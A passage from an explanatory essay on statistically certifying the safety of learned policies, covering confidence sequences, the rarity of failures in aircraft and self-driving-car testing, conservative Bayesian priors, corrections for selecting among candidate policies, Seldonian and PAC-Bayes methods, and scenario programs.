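The statistician Francis Anscombe called this practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, report that disapproval has done little to stop it. They cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. Vincent and colleagues advise robot testers to write down the number of rollouts in advance, and recommend *confidence sequences* for testers who want to continue until the results look good enough. These are bounds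 that remain valid however often the testers look at the data.

### Testing by betting

Confidence sequences come from sequential analysis, which Abraham Wald and others developed in the 1940s. A betting game explains how they work.

A gambler starts with £1 and bets that the robot will complete each trip safely, at odds that would be fair if p were exactly ε. At first, suppose the gambler stakes everything every time. A safe trip multiplies the money by 1/(1 − ε), and a violation wipes it out. If p = ε, the expected multiple is

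(1 − ε) × 1/(1 − ε) + ε × 0 = 1,

so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. If p is above ε, the gambler loses on average.

The testers approve the robot if the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ pounds, which is £20 for δ = 0.05. Suppose that p is at least ε and that the gambler stops on reaching this target. The game is then fair or unfavourable, and the gambler cannot borrow, so the expected final amount is at most £1. The final amount is never negative, and it is at least 1/δ pounds if the gambler reaches the target, so the probability of wrongly approving the robot is at most δ. This result is *Ville's inequality*. It covers the whole game, so the testers can check the gambler's money after every trip.

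After n safe trips, the gambler who stakes everything has (1 − ε)⁻ⁿ pounds. This reaches 1/δ when n = ln δ/ln(1 − ε), so the test again needs 2,995 safe trips. By the lower-bound argument, no stopping rule can approve a record without violations sooner. A violation leaves the gambler with nothing, and restarting the count is equivalent to giving them another pound after each loss.

A more cautious gambler can keep some money after a violation. Choose q below ε, and let a safe trip multiply the money by (1 − q)/(1 − ε) and a violation multiply it by q/ε. If p = ε, the expected multiple is (1 − q) + q = 1, so the game is still fair. With ε = 0.001 and q = 0.0005, each safe trip adds about 0.05% and each violation halves the money. Reaching £20 now takes 5,987 safe trips, plus about 1,385 more for each violation.

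Each multiplier is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the outcome if p = q divided by its probability if p = ε. Ramdas and colleagues explain that these bets make the money grow fastest when p = q. Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* uses the same product. A robot with p = 0.0005 needs about 19,500 trips on average to reach £20, and is certain to reach it eventually. The fixed plan that allows 12 violations needs about as many trips but rejects such a robot 18% of the time.

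Wald's test also has a lower limit, at which the testers reject the policy. If they set it at £0.20, a robot with p = 0.0005 or less fails the test at most 20% of the time, by the same argument with the bets reversed. A robot that hits someone once in a hundred trips usually fails after its third violation, at about 300 trips.

To turn the test into a bound, the gambler plays a separate game against each possible value of the violation probability, all at the same time. The testers discard a value once the money in its game reaches 1/δ, and the largest remaining value is the current upper bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is at least p after every trip. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct confidence sequences like this for the mean of any score between 0 and 1. The gambler can use the results of earlier trips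 to size each bet, but has to place it before the next trip starts.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's approach generalises the Chernoff bound, which applies Markov's inequality to a product of this kind at one chosen n. They use Ville's inequality instead, which covers every n at once. In their simulations, betting gave much narrower intervals than Hoeffding's inequality or the empirical Bernstein bound, even when they fixed the sample size in advance.

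A gambler who doesn't know how safe the robot is can hedge by putting £0.50 on the bet that stakes everything and £0.50 on the bet with q = 0.0005. A flawless robot then needs about 3,530 trips instead of 2,995, but a violation no longer loses all the money, because the second bet still has some left. This seems a good trade-off for testers who expect an occasional violation.

### One failure in a billion hours

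The strictest requirements in engineering are far beyond what any of these tests can certify. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a common requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, certifying the requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

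In 1993, Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies in parallel would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

They then considered whether fixing bugs during the test would help. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolates it. For one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. The fitted curve reached the required level after the 23rd bug, which would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause the most frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later repair takes longer to find and helps less. A repair can also introduce a new and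 worse bug, and testers need another long failure-free run to rule that out.

Engineers have also tried redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that engineers can't simply assume independence. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent programs would. Measuring such rare joint failures directly takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the whole system.

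The exception is a system that rarely receives inputs in service but runs quickly in tests. Butler and Finelli estimate that if such a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the first failure would appear after only 16 days of testing. They doubt that real-time control systems often allow this. A fast simulator can similarly speed up testing of a learned policy, but the certificate then applies to the simulated world.

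Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. They start from a prior that represents ignorance of the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system will run for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). This probability is one half when t = t₀, so an even chance of a billion hours without a failure requires a billion such hours first. An assessor who starts with strong evidence can do better, but then most of the final confidence comes from that earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software developers in 1993 had evidence that strong.

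### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as an episode and setting ε = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, they found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

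Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if that rate was similar to the human rate. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing this with 80% power would take about 11 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars had covered 270 million miles, just short of the 275 million in the first calculation. With no deaths in crashes involving the cars, the 95% upper bound would be 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate from 2013. After one death the bound would be 1.76, and after three it would be 2.87. The count has to include crashes that other drivers caused, because the human rate includes every death on the road. Even cars 80% safer than human drivers would have only a 55% chance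 of completing 275 million miles without a death.

Injuries are much more common, so the same mileage provides much more evidence about them. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in injuries with 80% power. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 208 in 270 million miles. If the driverless cars caused 42, about 80% fewer, the 95% upper bound on their injury rate would be about 20 per 100 million miles, and chance alone could hardly explain the difference.

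The comparison still depends on the figure for human drivers, and Kalra and Paddock warned that people under-report injuries and that human driving changes over time. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that developers usually update their cars while collecting road data. A record this long therefore tends to mix several policies, and the binomial formula doesn't certify any particular one of them. If the cars drove most of the miles after public release, the record also wouldn't refute Kalra and Paddock's argument about testing before release.

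### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message in which Lorenzo Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion for cases where accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety. Developers usually have other evidence too, which may include simulation results or a mathematical check of a simple emergency-stop system.

A Bayesian calculation can include such evidence in the prior. But few people can justify a complete probability distribution for p, and with few or no failures in the data, the answer depends heavily on the shape of that distribution. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial statement of belief and then assumes the least favourable prior that fits it.

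In the method of Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a probability θ that p is at most some design goal p₀, which is stricter than the tolerance ε. For a clean record, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at p₀, because a clean record is less likely there than at any smaller value. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above ε, where an unsafe policy is most likely to produce a clean record. Bayes' theorem then gives

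Pr(p ≤ ε | n clean episodes) ≥ θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ / [θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)ⁿ].

Suppose the delivery robot's designers aimed for p₀ = 0.0001 and the owner's tolerance is still 0.001. If the owner is 90% sure that the designers succeeded, she needs 830 clean trips to become 95% sure that p is within the tolerance. If she starts at 50%, she needs about 3,270 trips, and at 10% about 5,710.

Zhao and colleagues did the same for self-driving cars with a design goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the cars meet that goal, 69 million miles without a death would be enough to claim, with 95% probability, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. With 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, compared with 275 million from the standard formula.

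The lower-bound argument shows that the saving must come from the prior. The robot's 830 trips only raise the owner's confidence from 90% to 95%. A robot with p just above 0.001 completes 830 clean trips about 44% of the time, so the rule "approve after 830 clean trips" would be a very weak certificate. It is a reasonable decision rule only if the owner has good grounds for the initial 90%.

Failures can make the conservative method much stricter than the alternatives. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, supporting a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death required 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior and 3.88 billion with the conservative method, given 90% prior confidence in the design goal. The assessor had said only that p was probably below the goal, which allows for almost perfect cars, with p as low as the assumed minimum of 10⁻¹⁵. Such cars would be extremely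 unlikely to cause a death, so under the least favourable prior a single death removes most of the initial confidence.

The method can also carry evidence over from one version of a car's software to the next. If the old version has driven 69 million clean miles and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe that the new version meets the design goal.

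A prior that is cautious for one question may be too optimistic for another. Zhao and colleagues warn against reusing the worst-case prior for a bound on p when estimating, say, the average failure rate. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, works out the worst case separately for the probability that software runs without failure for a given period.

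Poor records cause a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. A log may record four failures but not which kind each one was. They found that attempts to use such logs cautiously can still make the software look much safer than the evidence justifies.

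Salako and Muhammad also describe "confidence bootstrapping", a proposal by Peter Bishop and colleagues for introducing self-driving cars in stages. Early deployment is small enough to limit the harm if the cars are unsafe. Each period without a failure then strengthens a conservative prediction about a limited future period, which the developer can use to decide how far to expand.

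## What if the policy was chosen using the data that certify it?

A certificate is valid for a policy that the testers fixed before collecting the data. But developers often test many candidates, pick the one with the best record, and quote the certificate computed from that record.

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate policies for the delivery robot and, unknown to her, every one of them has p = 0.005. She runs each policy for 1,000 independent trips. A given policy has only a 0.67% chance of a clean record, but the chance that at least one of the 100 has one is

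1 − (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 49%.

She picks that policy, and its 95% certificate, p ≤ 0.003, is false. If every record has at least one violation, the best one will probably have exactly one, and the resulting bound of 0.0047 is also false. The lowest of the 100 bounds is false about 98% of the time, although each bound on its own is false only 4% of the time.

Vincent and colleagues use a similar thought experiment with 100 identical policies. Choosing among them can't improve anything, so a low bound for the chosen policy only means that its rollouts were lucky. They prove that if m independent bounds each hold with confidence 1−δ, the lowest of them holds with confidence at least (1−δ)ᵐ. For 100 policies and δ = 0.05, this guaranteed confidence is about 0.6%.

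Selection does no harm if one policy is far better than the rest. If 99 of the candidates had p = 0.05, none would have a realistic chance of 1,000 clean trips, and the remaining policy's certificate would be about as reliable as if the developer had tested that policy alone. But she doesn't know in advance whether one policy is far better, so a certificate has to allow for the worst case.

Training is also a form of selection, because the algorithm keeps the policies that did well on its training episodes. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) considers an algorithm that may return any solution that looks safe on the data at confidence 1−δ. If it has M solutions to choose from, its chance of returning an unsafe one can be as high as min(1, δM). At δ = 0.05, 20 solutions are enough to remove the guarantee.

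### Fresh data

The simplest fix is to run the chosen policy on new trips and compute the bound from those alone. The policy is fixed before the new trips begin, so the binomial formula applies to them with an error rate of at most δ. This holds whichever policy the developer chose, however many candidates she tried, and whatever her reasons. In the example, the chosen policy would have to complete 2,995 new trips without a violation to pass at a tolerance of 0.001. With p = 0.005, its chance of doing so is about three in ten million.

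Thomas and colleagues build this fix into the learning algorithm, and call such algorithms *Seldonian*. The algorithm splits its data into two parts. It uses the first part to select one candidate that is predicted to perform well and pass the safety test. It then uses the second part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's unsafe behaviour. If the bound is low enough, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

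The candidate selection step can take the form of the safety test into account. A policy that earns the highest reward but is right at the safety limit would probably fail the test, so the algorithm does better to choose one with some safety margin.

The resulting guarantee is that the algorithm returns an unsafe policy with probability at most δ. An algorithm that always answered "No Solution Found" would also satisfy this guarantee, so users need to know how often the algorithm returns a useful policy. Thomas and colleagues recommend the approach mainly where an existing policy can stay in place if the search fails. In their insulin simulations, the fallback was the patient's initial dosing policy, and they report that one to five months of data were enough to improve on it safely.

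A *quasi-Seldonian* algorithm is one whose safety test relies on an approximation, such as Student's t-test. Such tests need less data but don't produce finite-sample certificates. The reinforcement-learning algorithm in the 2017 paper is quasi-Seldonian, so its good safety record in the insulin simulations is experimental evidence without a finite-sample proof. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same division of data to language models.

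Splitting is a serious drawback when data are scarce, because trips used for testing can't be used for learning. With a fast simulator, the loss can be trivial. Lu and Yi trained a policy on a small artificial problem with a tolerance of 0.13, using 168 million trajectories. They then randomly picked one of the 250,000 policies produced during training and tested it on 602,267 fresh trajectories, less than 0.4% of the number used for training. The observed violation rate was 0.1262, and the policy passed because their upper bound of 0.1279 was below the tolerance. Its true violation probability was 0.1260. They used Hoeffding's inequality for the bound, and the exact binomial formula would have given about 0.1269 from the same data.

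If a policy fails and the developer uses the failures to improve it, she needs new trips for the next test. Even then, the chance of passing a policy that exceeds the tolerance grows with repeated attempts. If she tests 20 policies, each just over the tolerance, on separate sets of new trips at δ = 0.05, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes.

She can prevent this by using error rate δ/2 for the first attempt, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third, and so on. These add up to at most δ, however many attempts she makes. At a tolerance of 0.001 and 95% confidence overall, the first attempt requires about 3,700 clean trips and the tenth about 9,900.

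### Counting the candidates

If the developer has no fresh data, she can make every certificate stricter by computing it with error rate δ/m, where m is the number of candidate policies. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any of the m certificates is false is at most δ. The certificate of whichever policy she picks is therefore true with probability at least 1 − δ.

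With 100 candidates, δ/m is 0.0005. A clean record over 1,000 trips now gives a bound of about 0.0076 instead of 0.003, and this larger bound is true for a policy with p = 0.005. To certify p ≤ 0.001, a candidate needs about 7,600 clean trips instead of 2,995. With a million candidates, the requirement rises only to about 16,800 because it grows with the logarithm of m.

The union bound can still require many trips in total. Testing all 100 candidates on 7,600 trips each takes 760,000 trips, whereas selecting a winner using 1,000 trips per candidate and then testing it on fresh trips takes about 103,000. The union bound is more attractive when the same data can be used to test every candidate, as when developers evaluate many policies from one log of past trips.

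Counting possible policies is also impractical for neural networks. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, is one of 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible networks. A union bound over all of them would require about 22 billion clean trips at a tolerance of 0.001. Bounds for scenario programs avoid this problem because they depend on the number of samples that determine the design instead of the number of possible designs.

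Vincent and colleagues use the slightly less strict *Šidák correction*, which gives each policy an error rate of 1 − (1−δ)^(1/m). It assumes that the rollouts of different policies are independent, so testers who run every policy on the same random scenarios have to use δ/m, the *Bonferroni correction*. The difference is small. For 20 policies and δ = 0.2, the error rate is 0.0111 with Šidák and 0.01 with Bonferroni.

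Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on the Shadow Hand, a simulated robot hand with 20 degrees of freedom that had to turn an egg to a target position. A planner produced 20 plans, each a fixed sequence of movements, assuming the egg had a standard density and friction. They then ran each plan 30 times, varying both at random. The cost of a run depended on how well the egg matched the target. For each plan, they computed an upper bound on the 70th percentile of its cost, and they chose the plan with the lowest bound.

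Over 500 repetitions with δ = 0.2, the chosen plan's uncorrected bound was too low more than 20% of the time, while the corrected bound stayed within that limit. The correction is modest in practice. The formula for sorted costs sets each plan's bound at the 24th-smallest of its 30 costs without the correction and at the 27th-smallest with it. Vincent and colleagues point out that earlier work on choosing the least risky of several controllers had missed the need for a correction.

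### Policies that choose at random

The developer doesn't have to divide δ equally. Before seeing the data, she can give each policy i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and compute its certificate with error rate δwᵢ. A clean record then gives a bound of about

(ln(1/wᵢ) + ln(1/δ))/n.

A policy that she expected to do well has a large weight and pays a small penalty. One that she thought unlikely pays more.

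This doesn't work directly for a continuous family of policies, where each individual policy would typically have weight zero. *PAC-Bayes bounds* solve the problem by certifying a randomised policy, which draws a network from a distribution Q at the start of each trip and uses it until the end. The developer chooses a *prior* distribution P over networks before seeing the data, and can choose Q afterwards. Let p_Q be the violation probability of the randomised policy, and let p̂_Q be its average violation rate on n random test scenarios, which the testers must be able to replay for different networks. With confidence 1−δ, for every Q at once,

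p_Q ≤ p̂_Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

Here KL(Q‖P) is the relative entropy, the average of ln(Q/P) over networks drawn from Q. It measures how far the data have moved Q from the developer's prior, P. If P is uniform over m policies and Q always picks the same one, KL(Q‖P) is ln m, and the formula becomes a union bound with a small extra term. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) states a bound of this type with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ), but the standard proofs produce the larger term. With 1,000 scenarios, using the larger term is equivalent to adding about 4 to the relative entropy.

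The square root makes this bound weak for rare violations, as it does in Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose 10,000 scenarios produce no violations, KL(Q‖P) is 20 and δ is 0.05. The bound is then 3.8%. A tighter version, which corresponds to the Chernoff bound, gives 0.28%.

The choice of prior matters a great deal. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) recommends learning the prior P from earlier data, such as previous tasks, because this can bring it closer to the final Q. In the standard version of this method, the data used to learn the prior must be separate from the data used in the bound, so some sample splitting is needed again.

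*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several difficulties in using PAC-Bayes for policies. Steps within an episode are correlated, the policy affects which states it visits, and estimates of its return can vary widely. Treating each episode as one yes-or-no observation avoids the problem of correlated steps and limits the variance.

The bound also applies only to the randomised policy. If the owner draws one network from Q and keeps it, that network could be much worse than average. Markov's inequality guarantees only that at most a tenth of the draws have a violation probability of 10p_Q or more.

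### Pruning before testing

A union bound gets looser with every candidate policy, including those with no realistic chance of being certified. If the developer drops those first and corrects only for the rest, using the same data for both steps, the remaining policies may be ones that had few violations in that data by chance.

*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of pruning valid by adding random noise. Its method, "safe noisy policy learning", looks for a policy that improves one average outcome without making others unacceptably worse than under a baseline policy. For each candidate, it computes a lower bound on how far each protected outcome is above its limit. It adds noise to the smallest of these bounds and keeps the candidate if the result exceeds a noisy threshold. It stops after keeping a preset number of candidates.

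The noise makes the selection *stable*, meaning that replacing one record changes the probability of any selection by at most a factor of eˢ, for some small s. The surviving list then depends only weakly on chance features of the sample, so the method can compute new bounds for the survivors from the whole data set, as long as it lowers the error rate to compensate. If s is 0.1/√n and the developer wants δ = 0.1 overall, Cho and colleagues' formula lowers the second step's rate to about 0.081. The method picks the survivor with the best estimated main outcome among those that pass, or returns the baseline if none passes.

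The method has two versions. One uses an empirical Bernstein bound and has a finite-sample guarantee. The other uses a normal approximation and has only an asymptotic guarantee, meaning that its error rate is sure to meet the target only in the limit of infinite data. Cho and colleagues report that the asymptotic version performs better in practice, but only the Bernstein version provides a certificate.

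They tried both on data from a technology company's trial of text messages, with 2,949 candidate rules for deciding who should get them. A rule had to improve user retention without raising costs by more than half. They report that the method found an acceptable rule up to 300% more often than data splitting and a Bonferroni correction over all the rules. It never returned an unacceptable one in these tests, although δ was 0.1. They had to estimate the rules' true effects from the pool of about 13,000 records that they resampled for the tests.

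The method bounds averages for one-step decisions, such as whether to send a message. A violation probability is an average, so the finite-sample version could certify p for such decisions. The method doesn't cover a delivery robot, which makes a long series of decisions in each trip.

### One set of bounds for every policy

The *Bellman distributional certificate* of Lu and Yi does cover sequences of decisions. It estimates how the environment responds to each action and uses the estimates to bound the violation probability of every policy in a large class. The method assumes finitely many states and actions. At each step, the policy chooses an action and incurs a known cost, and the environment moves at random to a new state. The cost at step h is weighted by γʰ, where γ < 1, and the episode is a violation if the weighted total exceeds a budget ℓ.

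The power-grid test described earlier used a standard model network with 14 connection points, or *buses*. Each state combined the battery's charge, the time of day and the level of demand, which gave 176 states. There were five actions, and so 880 state-action pairs. The budget ℓ was 0.30 and γ was 0.85. The learner could start the simulator from any pair and drew N next states from each.

**Track the remaining budget.** Let q(s, b, h) be the chance that the policy will overspend if it is in state s at step h with budget b left. Nothing else about the past matters. If the policy chooses action a at cost c, then

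q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b − γʰc, h + 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. At the last step, q is 1 if the policy has overspent and 0 otherwise. Working backwards from there to the first step gives the violation probability. Researchers call this kind of calculation a Bellman recursion.

The remaining budget can take any value, so the method measures it in small units, rounding the initial budget down and every cost up. It also stops after a fixed number of steps and sets aside enough of the budget to cover all later costs. As a result, every violation in the original problem is also a violation in the rounded one.

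In the power-grid test, the rounding unit was 0.0015 and the calculation covered 48 steps, so rounding errors could total as much as 0.072. With the reserve of 0.005 added, an episode with a cost above 0.223 could count as a violation even though the real limit was 0.30. A safe policy whose costs often fall between 0.223 and 0.30 may therefore fail the rounded test.

**Allow for errors in the transition probabilities.** For each pair of state and action, the learner has an observed distribution P̂ of next states. The method keeps every distribution P′ with KL(P̂‖P′) ≤ κ, where

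κ = ((d − 1) ln(N + 1) + ln(SA/δ))/N.

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and d is a known limit on how many next states are possible from any state-action pair. With confidence 1−δ, the true distributions for all SA pairs lie within these sets.

The sets include distributions that give some probability to next states that never appeared in the sample. In the power-grid test, with d = 4 and δ = 0.05, a next state that had not appeared in 1,500 samples could still have a probability of up to 2.1%. The rule of three would give 0.2% for a single pair. The 2.1% figure is larger because it covers all 880 pairs and every possible shape of each distribution.

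The method repeats the backward calculation, but at each step it uses whichever distribution in the set makes a violation most likely. This gives an upper bound U on p for each policy.

If the true distributions all lie within their sets, U ≥ p for every policy. The learner can therefore use all the data to choose any policy with U ≤ ε. There are roughly 5 to the power of 1.7 million policies in this example that react to the state, the remaining budget and the time, but they all depend on the same 880 distributions, so the union bound inside κ covers only those 880.

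The method succeeded in 59 of 60 trials at N = 1,500, using 1.32 million samples per trial. With N = 1,000 or less, it never returned a policy. Its early choices were overcautious, and it needed 5,000 samples per pair to find the best permitted policy in all 60 trials. All 599 policies it returned across all sample sizes were safe under the true model.

The learner chose from 145 candidate policies in this test. A union bound over them adds only about 5 to ln(1/δ), so the test doesn't show that a bound covering every policy was necessary.

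The assumptions also exclude many robots. The delivery robot's camera images don't form a manageable list of states, and testers can't put a real street into a chosen state thousands of times. Sensor noise can lead to a huge number of next states, and κ grows in proportion to d. Lu and Yi also assume a *planning oracle*, a solver that finds a nearly optimal policy among those that pass. In the power-grid test, the computer could check all 145. But they prove that, in general, finding the best deterministic policy under a chance constraint is NP-hard, even when the environment is known and involves no chance. Their proof turns the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, into a problem of this kind.

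### The price of a narrow margin

The data that the method needs depend on the *margin* ρ. Lu and Yi compare its result with the best policy whose rounded violation probability is at most ε − ρ. To return a safe policy whose total reward falls short of that policy's by at most η, the method needs a total number of samples of order

SA · [1/((1−γ)³η²) + 1/((1−γ)ρ²)],

apart from logarithmic factors, if d is fixed and the solver is exact. They also prove a lower bound of the same form: in the worst case, no method can succeed two thirds of the time with fewer samples than a constant multiple of this expression. In the problems behind the 1/ρ² term, each state has one safe action hidden among slightly more dangerous ones, and the learner has to identify almost all of the safe actions.

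Testing one fixed policy can take far fewer samples. With a tolerance of 0.001, it takes 2,995 episodes without a violation, or about 144,000 steps if each episode has 48. The margin ρ cannot exceed the tolerance, so 1/ρ² is at least a million. For 880 pairs and γ = 0.85, the second term alone is then about 5.9 billion samples.

Part of the difference comes from how close the policy's violation probability p is to the tolerance ε. When a fixed policy has p = ε − ρ and ρ is small, the required number of episodes grows roughly as ε/ρ². A robot with p = 0.0009 would need about 600,000 trips to have an 80% chance of passing at a tolerance of 0.001.

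That is still much less than 1/ρ², which is 100 million here. The factor ε reflects the small variance of rare events. Lu and Yi's proof of the upper bound loses this factor because it uses Pinsker's inequality, the same simplification that makes Hoeffding's bound so loose when violations are rare. Their lower bound doesn't show that the loss is unavoidable, because the problems used to derive the 1/ρ² term have tolerances of about 0.2. A certificate for all policies at once might therefore need far fewer samples at the small tolerances that safety usually requires.

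## How does the scenario approach certify a design made from the same samples?

Suppose the delivery robot brakes whenever someone comes within a set distance, and its engineers want to choose that distance from data. They draw n random street situations in a simulator and pick the shortest distance that avoids a collision in every one. A union bound doesn't work here because there are infinitely many distances to choose from, but the engineers can still certify the result without collecting new data.

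Assume that a longer braking distance never causes a collision that a shorter one would have avoided. Each situation then has a minimum safe distance, and the engineers choose the largest of the n minimums. The robot hits someone only in a new situation whose minimum is larger than the chosen distance. Let x be the distance that the minimum exceeds in a fraction ε of all situations. The violation probability p is above ε only if all n minimums are below x, and the chance of that is (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same formula as for the failure-free test. At 95% confidence, 2,995 situations are again enough for p ≤ 0.001, even though the engineers used all of them to choose the distance.

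The braking rule is a simple *scenario program*. In general, engineers draw n independent *scenarios* from the conditions in which the design will operate, then choose the design with the lowest objective value among those that satisfy the constraint in every scenario. The design consists of d numbers, called decision variables (the braking rule has one). Unlike a chance-constrained problem, a scenario program has a finite list of constraints, so standard software can often solve it. The engineers then need to know how often the design fails in a new scenario.

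The engineers also need to know how every possible design would have performed in each scenario. In a simulator, a scenario can be a random seed that fixes the weather, the sensor noise and how pedestrians behave, so they can replay it with a different braking distance. A video of a real trip is usually not enough, because the pedestrians might have reacted differently to a robot that braked earlier.

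### The scenarios that determine the design

A scenario is a *support constraint* if removing it changes the solution. For the braking rule, the only support constraint is the situation with the largest minimum distance. The engineers could delete all the others and still choose the same distance.

The main theorem applies to *convex* problems, in which any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. A convex scenario program with d decision variables has at most d support constraints, however many scenarios there are. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, used this fact in 2008 to prove that

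Pr(p > ε) ≤ Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ (n choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

The right-hand side is B(d − 1; n, ε), the binomial probability behind the Clopper-Pearson bound. A design with d decision variables that satisfies all n of its own scenarios therefore gets the same certificate as a fixed policy with d − 1 violations in n fresh episodes. When d is 1, only the term (1 − ε)ⁿ remains, as in the braking example. The theorem holds for any distribution of scenarios, and the engineers don't need to know the distribution.

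The proof is easiest for *fully supported* problems, which always have exactly d support constraints. Draw m scenarios, where m is at least d. One group of d scenarios supports the solution, and by symmetry each of the (m choose d) possible groups is equally likely to be that group. Now take the first d scenarios and find the best design for them alone. This design has some violation probability a. The first d scenarios support the solution to the whole problem exactly when their design also satisfies the other m − d scenarios, which has probability (1 − a)ᵐ⁻ᵈ. Averaging over the random value of a and adding up the groups gives

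(m choose d) · E[(1 − a)ᵐ⁻ᵈ] = 1 for every m ≥ d.

These equations fix all the moments of 1 − a, and only one distribution fits them, the one with Pr(a ≤ t) = tᵈ.

With n scenarios, p exceeds ε when the supporting group is one whose design has a > ε. Adding up over the groups again gives

Pr(p > ε) = (n choose d) ∫ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵈ · d·aᵈ⁻¹ da, with a running from ε to 1.

Repeated integration by parts turns this into the binomial sum. The bound is therefore exact for every fully supported problem, and the average value of p is d/(n + 1).

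Other convex problems sometimes have fewer than d support constraints. For these, Campi and Garatti replace the solution with a ball centred on it, which they enlarge until it touches the boundaries of d constraints. A new scenario that rules out the solution also cuts into the ball, so the ball's violation probability is at least as large as the solution's. The argument for fully supported problems then applies to the ball, except in some degenerate cases that need a further step. The binomial sum is only an upper bound for these problems.

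### How many scenarios?

Campi and Garatti illustrate the theorem by finding the strip of smallest vertical width that contains 1,650 random points in a plane. The three decision variables are the strip's slope, height and width. The chance that the strip misses more than 1% of the distribution is B(2; 1650, 0.01), or about 10⁻⁵. This figure is exact because the problem is fully supported. On average, the strip misses about 0.18% of the distribution.

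The smallest disk around the same points also has three decision variables, two for its centre and one for its radius. Two points far apart can determine the disk on their own, so 10⁻⁵ is only an upper bound here. An earlier theorem bounded the same probability by (n choose d)(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, which is 48.4 in this example, so the bound is vacuous.

For ten decision variables and an error rate of 10⁻⁵, Campi and Garatti calculate that a tolerance of 0.01 requires 2,942 scenarios, compared with 8,675 under the earlier theorem. A tolerance of 0.001 requires 29,513. The next table shows the results of their formula for other values of d at the same tolerance.

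| Decision variables d | Scenarios at 95% confidence | Scenarios at 99.999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 11,508 |
| 10 | about 15,700 | 29,513 |
| 100 | about 117,000 | about 148,500 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 billion | about 1 billion |

For large d, the required number of scenarios approaches d/ε and hardly depends on the confidence. At ε = 0.001, a neural network with a million parameters would need about a billion scenarios. The theorem wouldn't apply anyway, because averaging the parameters of two safe networks can produce an unsafe one.

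The engineers could instead test a ten-variable design on fresh data. The test would need only 3,000 of the 15,700 scenarios, leaving 12,700 for choosing the design. But the design might fail that test, whereas the theorem guarantees the result before they draw any scenarios. The theorem requires the design to satisfy every scenario, however, and that can make the design expensive.

### Discarding scenarios

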